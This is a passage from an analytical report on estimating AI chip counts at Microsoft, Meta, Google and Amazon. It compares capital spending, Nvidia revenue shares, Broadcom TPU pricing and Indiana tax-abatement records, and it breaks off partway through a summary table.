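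The number of data centers is a poor basis for estimating how many chips each one holds. Microsoft added 88 in the year to June 2026, but it didn't list them or give their sizes. BTW Media notes that it is unclear whether a "datacentre" in this count means a building, part of a larger campus or leased space. Dividing the year's $83.0 billion of equipment growth equally would give each one $944 million, or about 17,000 B200s, but Microsoft has said that Fairwater will hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

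Microsoft announced $3.3 billion for the first data center at the site and $4 billion for a second, a total of $7.3 billion. It didn't say how much of this, if any, was for servers. Two hundred thousand B200s would cost $10.8 billion with networking, so the $7.3 billion is probably mostly for construction.

The next table shows how far apart the possible estimates are, using Epoch AI's cost model and assuming B200s throughout.

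| Assumption about Fairwater | GPUs |
|---|---|
| It received an equal share of the year's equipment growth | 17,000 |
| The $7.3 billion covers the whole cost, including GPUs | 93,000 |
| The $7.3 billion covers only construction | 293,000 |
| The site has reached its planned size, with two gigawatts of IT power | 962,000 |

The highest estimate is 55 times the lowest. Choosing between them requires knowing how much power the site has in operation. 网易科技's *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍* (2026) puts Microsoft's worldwide capacity at about 12 gigawatts, with a plan to exceed 38 by 2032. At its full two gigawatts, Fairwater would equal a sixth of today's total, but Microsoft's company-wide accounts don't show how close it is to that size. Microsoft also uses the name Fairwater for a site in Atlanta, which further complicates the estimate.

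Microsoft's company-wide spending can at least test the highest estimate, that Fairwater had 962,000 GPUs by June 2026. Servers and networking for two gigawatts of these GPUs would cost about $52 billion, or 63% of the growth in Microsoft's computing equipment in the year to that date. Microsoft was also equipping dozens of other data centers and replacing old servers that year, so the estimate is very unlikely to be correct. The same test can't rule out 293,000 GPUs, which would account for about 19% of the growth.

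## Meta: three estimates of one company's purchases

Meta has said more about its GPUs than Microsoft has, and outsiders have estimated its purchases in several ways. Published figures for its 2024 purchases of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs range from 224,000 to 350,000. A simple calculation from Meta's capital spending gives nearly 700,000.

### A target for the fleet, not for the year

In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company aimed to have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, within a portfolio equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s. Meta (2024) repeated the target in March. It covers all the chips Meta would have by December, including the H100s it already had.

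Reuters' *Meta ramps up AI efforts by building chip arsenal, consolidating teams* (2024) correctly reported that Meta planned to "have" about 350,000 chips, but some readers took that total for a year's purchases. The Stack's *Llama 3 is in training* (2024) said Meta would add 350,000 during the year. Epoch AI also treats the target as a plan to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, which would be about 12.5% of the 2.7 million it thinks Nvidia sold.

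Omdia, a technology research firm, estimated that Meta had bought as many as 150,000 H100s in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. If so, Meta needed about 200,000 more to reach its target.

Meta never confirmed that it reached its target. It did disclose three large clusters, two with 24,576 H100s each and one with 100,000 that it built in late 2024. Together they hold about 149,000 GPUs, or 43% of the target, but the total is lower if Meta built the largest cluster by expanding the other two.

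Meta's broader forecast of 600,000 H100-equivalents is harder to reconcile with outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 603,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia GPUs at the end of 2024 and notes that this matches the forecast, but the forecast also included other suppliers' chips. With AMD's GPUs, Epoch AI's total is 829,000, which is 38% above the forecast, and even the low end of its 90% confidence interval is 658,000. The forecast and Epoch AI's total could still both be right if Meta was counting only installed chips, because Epoch AI estimates that 562,000 H100-equivalents were running at the time.

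### Omdia's 224,000

In December 2024 Omdia estimated that Meta had bought 224,000 Hoppers that year, compared with 485,000 for Microsoft, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google. It also estimated that Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 GPUs, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald.

Omdia's estimates for 2023 and 2024 add up to 374,000 Hoppers for Meta, 7% above the target of 350,000. Most of the apparent conflict between 224,000 and 350,000 therefore comes from comparing purchases in 2024 alone with a whole fleet. The agreement isn't strong evidence, though, because the 150,000 for 2023 was an upper figure and the 2024 count includes H200s, which Meta didn't mention in its target.

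It is unclear whether the 224,000 covers the whole year. Fortune (2024) reported Omdia's estimates on December 19 as purchases "over the course of this year", without saying whether Omdia had projected the last weeks. Epoch AI suspects the figure covers only part of the year because Omdia's total for Nvidia is well below Epoch AI's. But Omdia's total may be the one in BTW Media's *Nvidia's AI dominance challenged by AMD and custom silicon*, which is over two million Hoppers for Nvidia's twelve largest customers. If so, the gap is weak evidence for a part-year figure, because smaller buyers could easily account for the 700,000 difference.

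If Omdia counted only three quarters, the same pace would give Meta 299,000 Hoppers for the full year and a fleet of about 449,000, nearly 100,000 more than its own target. This is possible, and Epoch AI thinks Meta may have bought more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells than it had planned, but Omdia's figure fits the target better if it covers the full year.

### The capex calculation on its own

Meta's capex rose 84% to $72.2 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics, so it was about $39.2 billion in 2024. Applying the standard 68% hardware share and the H100 cluster price of $38,300 per GPU to the 2024 figure gives 697,000 GPUs. That is three times Omdia's estimate for Hoppers alone, and 76% more than its estimate for Hoppers and MI300s combined.

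The main problem is that the 68% describes a finished AI data center, while Meta's spending also covers ordinary servers for its social networks and buildings that it will fill in later years. Meta also designs its own accelerator, the MTIA. Omdia estimated that Meta deployed about 1.5 million MTIAs in 2024, while Epoch AI mentions only "hundreds of thousands." MTIAs are much less powerful than H100s, so a count of Meta's accelerators would be a poor measure of its computing capacity.

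Omdia's other figures suggest a lower share. It expected Microsoft to spend $31 billion on servers in 2024, which is 41% of the roughly $76 billion in capex implied by Platformonomics' figures. Omdia also estimated that 43% of the world's server spending went to Nvidia. If both percentages held for Meta, it paid Nvidia $6.9 billion, enough for 230,000 Hoppers at $30,000 each. This is almost the same as Omdia's own count, but it can't confirm it because Omdia supplied most of the inputs. The 43% is also a world average. If Nvidia got 60% of Meta's server spending, the estimate would be 322,000.

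In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capex would go to its "core business" and not to generative AI. Meta's core business includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users, which also run on GPUs, so more than half of the capex could still go to AI data centers. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the capex goes to AI, with 49% for generative AI and 21% for recommendations. This split is consistent with Meta's statement.

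### Starting from Nvidia's sales

The other way to estimate Meta's purchases begins with the seller. Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI estimates how many chips that revenue represents. An analyst then needs Meta's share:

Meta's GPUs = Nvidia's GPU sales × Meta's share of data center revenue × price adjustment

GPU sales exclude the models that Nvidia makes for China, which Meta has no reason to buy. The price adjustment, the factor of 1.03 to 1.06, accounts for large buyers' discounts.

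Epoch AI took the shares from Omdia and from analysts at Bloomberg. To convert Omdia's estimates of chip numbers into shares of revenue, Epoch AI assumed that Omdia's five large US buyers accounted for 45% of Nvidia's total revenue and divided that 45% among them in proportion to the number of chips each bought. The table leaves out the fifth buyer, Oracle.

| Share of Nvidia's total revenue | Bloomberg, August 2024 | Bloomberg, January 2025 | Omdia, rescaled |
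|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 19% | 18% |
| Meta | 10% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| Amazon | 6% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| Google | 7% | 5.6% | 6.3% |

Epoch AI settled on 9.5% as Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue. Data center sales made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and Meta presumably bought few gaming GPUs, so its share of data center revenue was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%. Eleven percent of 2.7 million Hoppers is 297,000, or 306,000 to 315,000 with the price adjustment. The count would be lower if the 2.7 million includes Hoppers made for China.

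The conversion assumes that Meta buys as much Nvidia networking equipment per GPU as other customers do, but it may buy less. Meta connected one of its two 24,576-GPU clusters with Nvidia's InfiniBand network and the other with switches from Arista and of its own design. Networking is 15 to 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue, so if Meta bought half the usual amount per GPU, the same revenue share would represent about 10% more GPUs.

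Nvidia's filings also mention large customers without naming them. Matching these to cloud companies is unreliable because, as *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* explains, most of the large direct customers in the filings are companies like Dell and HPE, which put the GPUs into servers and sell them on. In early 2024 Platformonomics guessed that a customer that had spent $3.9 billion in three quarters was Meta. At roughly $30,000 per H100, that would be 130,000 GPUs, not far from Omdia's 150,000 for 2023. But the same approach gave Microsoft 385,000 H100s, more than twice Omdia's figure.

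The next table collects the estimates for 2024.

| Basis | Hoppers Meta bought in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Meta's target, minus 150,000 bought in 2023 | 200,000 |
| Omdia | 224,000 |
| Capex, with Omdia's server percentages | 230,000 |
| 11% of Nvidia's sales, with price adjustment | 306,000–315,000 |
| Meta's target, read as one year's purchases | 340,000–350,000 |
| 68% of capex at the H100 cluster price | 697,000 |

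The last two rows are based on mistakes, and excluding them leaves a range of about 200,000 to 315,000. The top of that range is more than one and a half times the bottom, even though Meta had announced its target in advance.

### Using capex to check the share

Analysts' published shares mostly date from 2024 and early 2025. To extend them through 2025, Epoch AI compared Meta's implied spending on Nvidia products with its capex:

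Nvidia's part of Meta's capex = Meta's share × Nvidia's data center revenue ÷ Meta's capex

If Meta's share is fixed at 11%, the fraction of its capex that goes to Nvidia rises quickly in 2023, reaches about 30% in 2024, and then falls in 2025. Epoch AI thought a fall was unlikely, since AI was presumably the reason Meta's capex was growing so fast. It therefore raised Meta's share for 2025 to about 13%, which makes the fraction rise slightly that year.

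The fraction fell because Meta's capex grew faster than Nvidia's revenue. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's data center revenue was 75% higher than a year earlier. If it had grown at that rate for all of 2025, Meta's share of it would have had to rise only from 11% to 11.6% to keep Nvidia's part of the capex constant (11 × 1.84 ÷ 1.75). The rest of the increase to 13% depends on the judgment that Nvidia's part should have risen. Epoch AI acknowledges that one could argue for a larger rise.

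It might instead have stayed flat if Meta spent more on buildings for future GPUs, or bought more from AMD, whose chips made up about a fifth of Meta's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Nvidia's statements aren't enough to tell which happened. For most of 2025 it said that large cloud providers brought in about half of its data center revenue, but Epoch AI takes that category to exclude Meta, which has no cloud business. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers, a group that includes Meta, brought in a little over 50%. Epoch AI lowered its estimates of all five companies' shares for that quarter to match this figure.

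The choice between 11% and 13% changes the estimate of Meta's fleet by much less than the estimate's overall uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Nvidia fleet grew from 603,000 to 1.84 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Using 11% for the year would reduce that increase by about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 75,000 GB200s. The 90% confidence interval for the fleet is 1.42 to 2.37 million.

### A direct estimate from capex

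Epoch AI also sketched a model that estimates Nvidia purchases from capex rather than from the analysts' shares. For 2025, the model attributes about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Meta and about 18% to Microsoft. Epoch AI considers these results consistent with the analysts' estimates and leaves a full model for later work.

The two results are in almost the same ratio as the companies' capex. Meta's $72.2 billion was 61% of Microsoft's $118 billion, and 11 is 61% of 18. So whatever its detailed assumptions, the model implies that Nvidia receives nearly the same fraction of capex from both companies. That is a reasonable starting point, but the true fractions could differ because, for example, Microsoft rents out ordinary servers to cloud customers and Meta buys more from AMD.

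The direct results are also about 15% below the shares that Epoch AI adopted for 2025, which were 13% for Meta and 21% for Microsoft. For Meta, the direct model gives the same figure that Epoch AI had before the capex check led it to raise its estimate. Two calculations from the same capex give different answers because analysts can assume different amounts of it went to Nvidia.

### How independent are the estimates?

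Omdia calculates its estimates partly from companies' published capital spending, along with server shipments and information from suppliers, according to the Financial Times report. Epoch AI used Omdia's figures as one of its sources for Meta's share, and adjusted that share to fit capex. For 2025 it also required the Nvidia spending of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to be in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, to match the trend in their capex. Any agreement between Meta's final share and capex is therefore partly a result of the method.

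This means the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction. If Meta put five percentage points more of its 2025 capex into land and buildings than analysts assumed, it would have had $3.6 billion less for hardware, the price of 67,000 B200s at the cluster price. Each estimate that relied on capex would then tend to be too high.

Nvidia's revenue is better evidence because it comes from the seller's accounts, but it only limits how many GPUs all buyers together could have bought. Even Nvidia's statements about its largest customers are partly estimates, because many of them buy through server makers and Nvidia has to work out where the GPUs end up. Meta's target is the only 2024 figure that came from the buyer, and it supports the lower estimates only when combined with Omdia's number for 2023.

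Capex will be a poorer guide to Meta's Nvidia purchases in 2026. Meta has agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, with shipments starting in the second half of the year, according to ABI Research. If AMD equipment costs about as much per watt as Epoch AI's model assumes for Nvidia's, each gigawatt would cost $26 billion, or 19% of the roughly $140 billion in capex Meta expects for 2026. Assigning all of Meta's AI hardware spending to Nvidia would then overstate the number of Nvidia GPUs it bought.

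Meta has also begun to rent GPUs, which its capex doesn't include. In 2025 it signed contracts worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave and $10 billion with Google, and reportedly one worth $20 billion with Oracle. Little of this capacity was running by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that it amounted to 91,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 2.31 million that Meta owned.

### Hyperion: $27 billion for buildings

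Meta owns 20% of Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana, through a joint venture with Blue Owl, which is also an investor in the buildings at Abilene. Platformonomics puts the project's cost at $27 billion.

The venture owns the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, which Meta will lease. Meta will probably buy the servers separately, as Oracle does at Abilene. If so, none of the $27 billion buys accelerators. An analyst can still use the figure to estimate how many the site might hold, but must first choose a construction cost and a type of GPU. The table uses the B300 throughout for comparison, although Meta won't start leasing the buildings until 2028 and will probably install newer chips.

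| Treatment of the $27 billion | IT power | B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site including GPUs, at $38 billion per gigawatt | 0.71 GW | 315,000 |
| All servers and networking, at the cluster price | 1.04 GW | 460,000 |
| Buildings only, at Abilene's $18 billion per gigawatt | 1.5 GW | 665,000 |
| Buildings only, at the standard $12 billion per gigawatt | 2.25 GW | 997,000 |

The first two rows treat construction money as if it paid for chips. The last two give a possible capacity, which Meta would have to spend much more to fill. Servers and networking for 2.25 gigawatts would cost $58.5 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate. The same power would run about 647,000 GPUs in Vera Rubin systems, and the racks alone would cost $82 billion at Bernstein's price.

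Meta pays to use the site and has also guaranteed the other investors' returns in case it doesn't renew the lease. The guarantee makes the deal riskier for Meta than an ordinary lease, but it doesn't add any GPUs.

The venture also makes Meta's accounts harder to read. When Meta transferred assets to it, those assets left Meta's gross property and equipment, and an analyst working from asset growth could mistake the drop for the retirement of old equipment. Meta keeps the project off its balance sheet because it says it doesn't control the venture, though its auditor doesn't entirely agree, according to Platformonomics. If Meta had to include the venture in its accounts, its property would rise by billions of dollars without any new chips, and an analyst could mistake the increase for purchases. Epoch AI avoids the question in its chip counts by assigning jointly owned computing capacity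 to the company that controls it, whoever has legal title, and expects Hyperion to be such a case.

For now, the effect on Meta's hardware share is small. If Meta had paid the $27 billion itself over three years, its capex would be $9 billion a year higher, compared with the $140 billion it expects to spend in 2026. Leaving out that $9 billion would raise a hardware share of 68% to 72%. Meta's recent growth in capex matters far more. Its capex from July to September 2026 was $34.9 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2024.

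## Amazon and Google: chips designed in-house

Microsoft, Meta and Oracle buy most of their accelerators from Nvidia, so analysts can start from a published GPU price. Google and Amazon also buy Nvidia GPUs, but most of their accelerators are their own designs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Neither company publishes what it pays for these chips, and they have no open-market price.

### Who gets paid for an in-house chip

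Nvidia's price for a GPU covers its design, manufacture, memory, assembly and profit. Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU and pays Broadcom, a chip company, to turn it into a design that a factory can make. Broadcom orders the chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and charges Google for the finished module. Amazon does more of the work itself. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with help from the chip design firms Marvell and Alchip, which reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU.

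Development costs for in-house chips mostly fall outside capex. A usable chip takes years to design, and Annapurna developed Trainium2 with engineers from Anthropic, the chip's main user, according to The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. Amazon records its designers' pay as a research and development expense. A company that buys GPUs pays for Nvidia's designers through the price of the chip, which counts as capex. Capex therefore understates the full cost of in-house chips. The lower cost per chip is still the right one for estimating the number of chips, because the capital spending being divided by it also excludes development.

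Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data estimates the price of a TPU from its parts. It adds up the processor, the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's packaging and smaller items such as power delivery and testing, then allows for Broadcom's gross margin:

price to Google = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI puts the margin at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50 to 65%. A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,050 to make, so its price could be anywhere from $10,100 to $14,400 depending on the margin alone. The table compares four chips, and its Trainium2 figure is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what each chip costs Amazon.

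| Chip | Manufacturing cost | Price to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | About $6,400 | $30,000–40,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 |
| Google TPUv6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | No estimate | About $4,000 |

A B200 costs only a little more to make than a TPUv7 but sells for about three times as much. Capex is therefore a poor guide even to which company has the most computing capacity. Epoch AI found that, of the four largest owners, Google had the most at the end of 2025, although Amazon and Microsoft both spent more that year.

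### Google's $6,000 TPU

Google paid Broadcom an estimated $12 to $13 billion for TPUs in 2025. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue that year and said in the third quarter that custom accelerators made up 65% of it, which suggests $13 billion for the full year. If Google accounted for about 90% of that, it paid roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI also got $12 to $13 billion by increasing Google's 2024 payments of $7 to $7.5 billion by 75%, the growth in Google's capex. Because this second calculation relies on Google's capex, it isn't an independent check on a chip estimate based on that capex.

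Epoch AI estimates that Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025. It got that number by dividing Google's payments by modeled chip prices. Dividing the payments by 2 million therefore gives back the average modeled price, $6,000 to $6,500 per chip, rather than an observed price.

The average covers several chip generations. Epoch AI's median prices are $4,100 for the TPUv6e, $6,000 for the older but larger TPUv5p, and $12,000 for the TPUv7, which entered production in the second half of the year. If Google had bought only the v6e and v7, an average of $6,250 would mean that 27% were v7s. The prices cover only the module. Broadcom reports networking separately, and Google also has to pay for the rest of the server.

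### Anthropic's $35,000 TPU

Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s directly from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip ownership data. In March 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that Anthropic was off to a good start on a gigawatt of TPU computing for the year. Epoch AI assumes 1,700 watts of IT power per chip, so a gigawatt would run about 600,000 chips. Dividing $21 billion by 600,000 gives about $35,000 per TPU.

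However, Epoch AI doesn't connect the orders to that gigawatt, and other evidence suggests the orders exceed it. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, a secondhand summary, says Broadcom would sell Anthropic about 400,000 TPUv7s for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, $21 billion would buy 840,000 chips, enough for 1.4 gigawatts, though some of them could arrive after 2026.

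Anthropic also rents TPUs from Google, which makes it harder to tell which chips Tan's gigawatt includes. Anthropic's October 2025 agreement gave it access to up to a million TPUs and well over a gigawatt in 2026, according to Hashrate Index. Anthropic would buy 400,000 of those TPUs. If Tan meant total power, a gigawatt would run only about 490,000 chips, and the price per chip would rise to $43,000, even further from the reported $25,000.

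The next table breaks the gap between $6,250 and $35,000 into three steps.

| Figure | Price per TPU | Increase | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average TPU Google bought in 2025 | $6,250 | | |
| TPUv7 module, price to Google | $12,000 | 1.9 times | Newer, larger chip |
| TPUv7 sold to Anthropic | $25,000 | 2.1 times | More equipment, perhaps a higher margin |
| $21 billion divided by 600,000 chips | $35,000 | 1.4 times | Orders cover more than a gigawatt |

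A higher margin alone is unlikely to explain the second increase, because Broadcom would need a gross margin of 80% to charge $25,000 for a bare module that costs about $5,050 to make. The rest of the hardware could explain the whole increase, since multiplying $12,000 by the standard factors for a server (1.64) and a network (1.23) gives $24,200. But those factors come from Nvidia systems and may not suit a cheaper chip, since a cable or a power supply costs the same whichever chip it is attached to. Broadcom may still charge Anthropic more than it charges Google, and Google may receive something for its design. The companies haven't published a breakdown.

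A TPUv7 costs about $12,000 as a chip and perhaps $25,000 with its share of the server or cluster included. An analyst who divided Google's spending on "servers and networking equipment" by the chip price would count about twice as many TPUs as the money could buy.

Google also buys Nvidia GPUs, which complicates the calculation further. Epoch AI attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Google, or roughly $18 billion, which would pay for about 400,000 GPUs at $45,000 each, including networking. Google therefore paid Nvidia more than it paid Broadcom for TPUs, but got a fifth as many chips. The two payments total about $30.5 billion for 2.4 million accelerators. Dividing that total by the GPU price gives 680,000 chips, while dividing it by the average TPU price gives 4.9 million.

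The average TPU price also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a shift to more powerful models. At $12,000 each, they would cost $9.6 billion. An analyst who divided that by the 2025 average price would estimate 1.5 million TPUs.

### New Carlisle: $11 billion and half a million chips

Amazon's largest Trainium site is a campus near New Carlisle, Indiana. It is part of Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. In April 2024 Amazon announced that it would invest an estimated $11 billion in the campus. Indiana's economic development agency said the buildings would contain servers, storage drives and networking equipment (IEDC 2024), but news reports from the time don't give the share of the $11 billion that would pay for this equipment.

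The amount is uncertain in other ways too. *Council members asking Amazon to pay despite tax abatement* (Parrott, 2026) values the project that the county approved in August 2024 at $14 billion. ABC57's *County Council advances tax abatements for Amazon Data Center* reports that the county thought Amazon might take 20 to 30 years to finish the $11 billion project. Amazon announced a further $15 billion in 2025 for other sites in northern Indiana, so an analyst shouldn't add it to New Carlisle's total.

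In October 2025 Amazon said that Project Rainier had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. It said the project spanned multiple data centers, but the head of AWS said in an interview that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. SiliconANGLE (2025) placed them in the first seven buildings of the Indiana campus, in New Carlisle, and expected the site to pass a million by the end of the year, but Amazon's forecast of a million covered all the Trainium2 chips running Anthropic's Claude models, not just those at that site. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had about 714,000 in late December.

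The $11 billion was for 16 buildings, which would hold about 1.04 million Trainium2s, based on Epoch AI's estimates of 910 megawatts for the buildings and 871 watts per chip. That works out to $10,500 per chip, including the buildings. Dividing the $11 billion by 500,000 chips gives $22,000 per chip, more than five times Amazon's estimated unit cost, but those chips filled only seven of the buildings.

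At the standard $12 billion per gigawatt for construction, 910 megawatts of buildings would cost $10.9 billion without any computers, so the $11 billion could be a budget for construction alone. It could also date from a smaller plan. The next table shows what an analyst who knew only the $11 billion might have estimated.

| Treatment of the $11 billion | Price per chip | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|
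| All of it buys Trainium2s | $4,000 | 2.75 million |
| 68% buys Trainium2s | $4,000 | 1.87 million |
| 68% buys B200 clusters | $54,100 | 138,000 |
| All of it is construction | None | Can't be estimated |

### The split in the tax records

Local tax records can help separate spending on buildings from spending on equipment, because governments often tax the two differently. In 2024 St. Joseph County gave Amazon a 50% discount on property tax for the buildings for ten years and an 85% exemption for equipment. Hometown News Now reports that the exemption covers servers and lasts 35 years. Press reports don't give the value of the buildings or the equipment, but because the discounts differ, the tax paid and the tax saved are enough to estimate the split.

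Amy Drake, a county council member, said Amazon would pay about $12.6 million in the first year and save over $50 million, according to WVPE's *Council Republicans ask Amazon to give back some data center tax break* (2026). Let *B* be the full yearly tax on the buildings and *E* the full tax on the equipment, in millions of dollars:

- tax paid: 0.50*B* + 0.15*E* = 12.6
- tax saved: 0.50*B* + 0.85*E* = 50

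Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.70*E* = 37.4, so *E* is $53.4 million and *B* is $9.2 million. Equipment accounts for 85% of the full tax.

The figure for the buildings is plausible. Mazurek (2024) reported in *St. Joseph County officials eye tax breaks for massive Amazon data center* that the county expected $2.3 million a year from each building shell before the discount. At that rate, $9.2 million is the tax on four shells, and Amazon had planned to complete the first four by the end of 2024. The first bill may therefore reflect the site at an early stage.

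The result depends on how far "over $50 million" Amazon's savings were. If Amazon saved $55 million, equipment makes up 90% of the tax, and the buildings' part covers only three shells. Parrott wrote that Amazon had nearly $38 million of tax abated in the first half of 2026, which would be about $76 million over a full year. That doesn't fit these figures, because with these discounts a company that pays $12.6 million can't save more than $71 million.

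The county's forecast from 2024 gives a similar split. Amazon would still pay more than $722 million over 35 years, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. If that is the remaining 15% of the tax on equipment, the exemption is worth $4.1 billion, close to the $4 billion in Parrott (2026), in *Council members ask Amazon to renegotiate data center tax break*. The full tax on equipment would then average $138 million a year, compared with $37 million for 16 shells, or 79% of the total. (The same 2024 article gives Amazon's net savings as $1.9 billion, without explaining the calculation.)

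An analyst still shouldn't use 79% or 85% as the hardware share. The equipment exempt under the Indiana Code includes storage, ordinary servers, and generators and other backup power, though Epoch AI's cost model counts backup power as construction. But assessors normally reduce the value of equipment as it ages, so its share of the tax may be lower than its share of the original spending. Converting the tax into dollars of equipment also requires the tax rate. A tax of $53.4 million corresponds to about $2.7 billion of equipment at 2%, but about $1.8 billion at 3%.

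Assessed values can also change later. Lin (2026) reported in *Amazon challenge of data centers’ value could reduce tax payments* that Amazon is challenging the valuation of its data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Some filings don't break down the total. In Sidney, Ohio, Amazon's request gave a single figure of about $3 billion, according to Dayton Daily News' *Sidney council approves tax abatement for Amazon ‘megaproject’*.

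### Modeled costs that only repeat the power estimate

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives a capital cost for each stage of the campus. An analyst might mistake these costs for the spending figure that Amazon hasn't published, but dividing each cost by the IT power shows how it was derived.

| Stage | IT power | Capital cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings 1–7, June 2025 | 398 MW | $15.1 billion | $37.9 billion |
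| Buildings 1–11, December 2025 | 626 MW | $23.7 billion | $37.9 billion |
| Buildings 1–16, March 2026 | 910 MW | $34.5 billion | $37.9 billion |
| Buildings 1–18, October 2026 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | $37.9 billion |
| Buildings 1–32, planned for 2028 | 1,925 MW | $72.9 billion | $37.9 billion |

As with Colossus, every cost is just the power multiplied by the standard $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland*, about a site in Mississippi, has nearly the same ratio, with $8.6 billion for 228 megawatts. Estimating chips from such a cost reverses the multiplication. With $26 billion of the $38 billion going to servers and networking:

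chips = (power × $38 billion × 26/38) ÷ ($26 billion × power per chip) = power ÷ power per chip

Hardware accounts for $10.3 billion of the $15.1 billion for the first seven buildings. At $26 per watt, a Trainium2 that needs 871 watts has an implied cluster price of $22,600. Dividing the hardware spending by that price gives about 457,000 chips, as does dividing 398 megawatts by 871 watts. The second calculation doesn't independently confirm the first, because the hardware spending and the price per chip both use the same $26 per watt, which cancels out in the division.

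Using a chip price from another source avoids the circular reasoning but can give an absurd answer. At $4,000 per chip, the $10.3 billion would buy 2.6 million Trainium2s, which would need more than 2.2 gigawatts in buildings that have 398 megawatts. The implied price of $22,600 per chip is close to the $22,000 from dividing Amazon's announced $11 billion investment by its stated number of chips, but this is a coincidence because that investment was for more than twice as many buildings.

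The modeled cost is probably too high for this site, because the $26 per watt comes from Nvidia systems. A TPUv7 at $25,000 and 1,700 watts costs about $15 per watt. If Trainium2 systems cost the same per watt as the TPUv7, the first seven buildings cost about $10.6 billion, 30% less than the modeled $15.1 billion.

The power estimate has its own weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers usually estimates power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside. The power per chip is also uncertain, because for chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power by 1.74, a ratio taken from a GB200 rack. Amazon's statement provides an independent check, since 500,000 chips in 398 megawatts would have 796 watts each, 9% less than Epoch AI's figure.

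Buildings 17 and 18 may contain Trainium3 rather than Trainium2. They added 127 megawatts and 132,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,040 per megawatt, compared with 754 for Trainium2. The later buildings, where Epoch AI assumes Trainium3, have almost the same ratio as these two. An analyst who divided all 1,037 megawatts by 871 watts per chip would count 1.19 million Trainium2s, but some of those chips are probably Trainium3s.

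### Amazon's company-wide spending

Amazon's total capex doesn't settle the question either, partly because it includes warehouses. Applying the standard hardware share and the B200 cluster price to the $78.7 billion total for the third quarter of 2026 gives 989,000 GPUs. Using AWS's capex alone gives 642,000, which still counts AWS's ordinary cloud servers as AI hardware.

Trainium's low price causes a larger problem. In Epoch AI's rough timeline, Amazon received about 1.1 million Trainium2s in 2025. At $4,000 each, they would cost $4.4 billion, or about 3% of Amazon's roughly $130 billion in capex that year. An error of one percentage point in that share would change the estimate by about 325,000 chips.

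Amazon's own disclosure is far better evidence. In February 2026 the company said that over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI had previously estimated about 2.5 million from the Project Rainier sites, and its *Changelog* records that it lowered this figure to match Amazon's. A version of that method starts with 714,000 chips at New Carlisle and 320,000 in Mississippi. It assumes that the two sites held 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of Amazon's total. This gives an estimated total of 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

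Epoch AI's power estimate implies that New Carlisle held 1.04 million Trainium2s by March 2026. Adding the 320,000 in Mississippi brings the two sites to 1.36 million, which would leave only about 40,000 of the disclosed total of 1.4 million for Amazon's own services and every other customer. Either Amazon received many more Trainium2s after February, or some of the buildings were partly empty or held other chips.

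## How the errors combine, and how other methods compare

The table shows the calculation for eight examples from the seven cases, done as an outsider might first do it, with a prominent spending figure and standard shares and prices. The ratio is the estimated count divided by the best independent count, so a ratio below one means the estimate is too low.

| Case | Spending figure | Estimated count | Best independent count | Ratio | Main source of error |
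|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £175.9 million contract | 5,100 | 5,448 | 0.94 | Errors in price and hardware share, which nearly cancel |
| JUPITER | €273 million contract | 6,900 | 24,000 | 0.29 | Price |
| CoreWeave, added in 2024 | $8.7 billion cash capex | 151,000 | 197,000 | 0.77 | Hardware share |
| Colossus and Colossus II, end of 2025 | $18.8 billion AI capex, 2023–2025 | 266,000 | 450,000 | 0.59 | Hardware share |
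| Abilene, eight buildings | $40 billion reported order | 739,000 | 400,000 | 1.85 | What the figure covers |
| Fairwater, first data center | $3.3 billion announced | 42,000 | 178,000 | 0.24 | What the figure covers |
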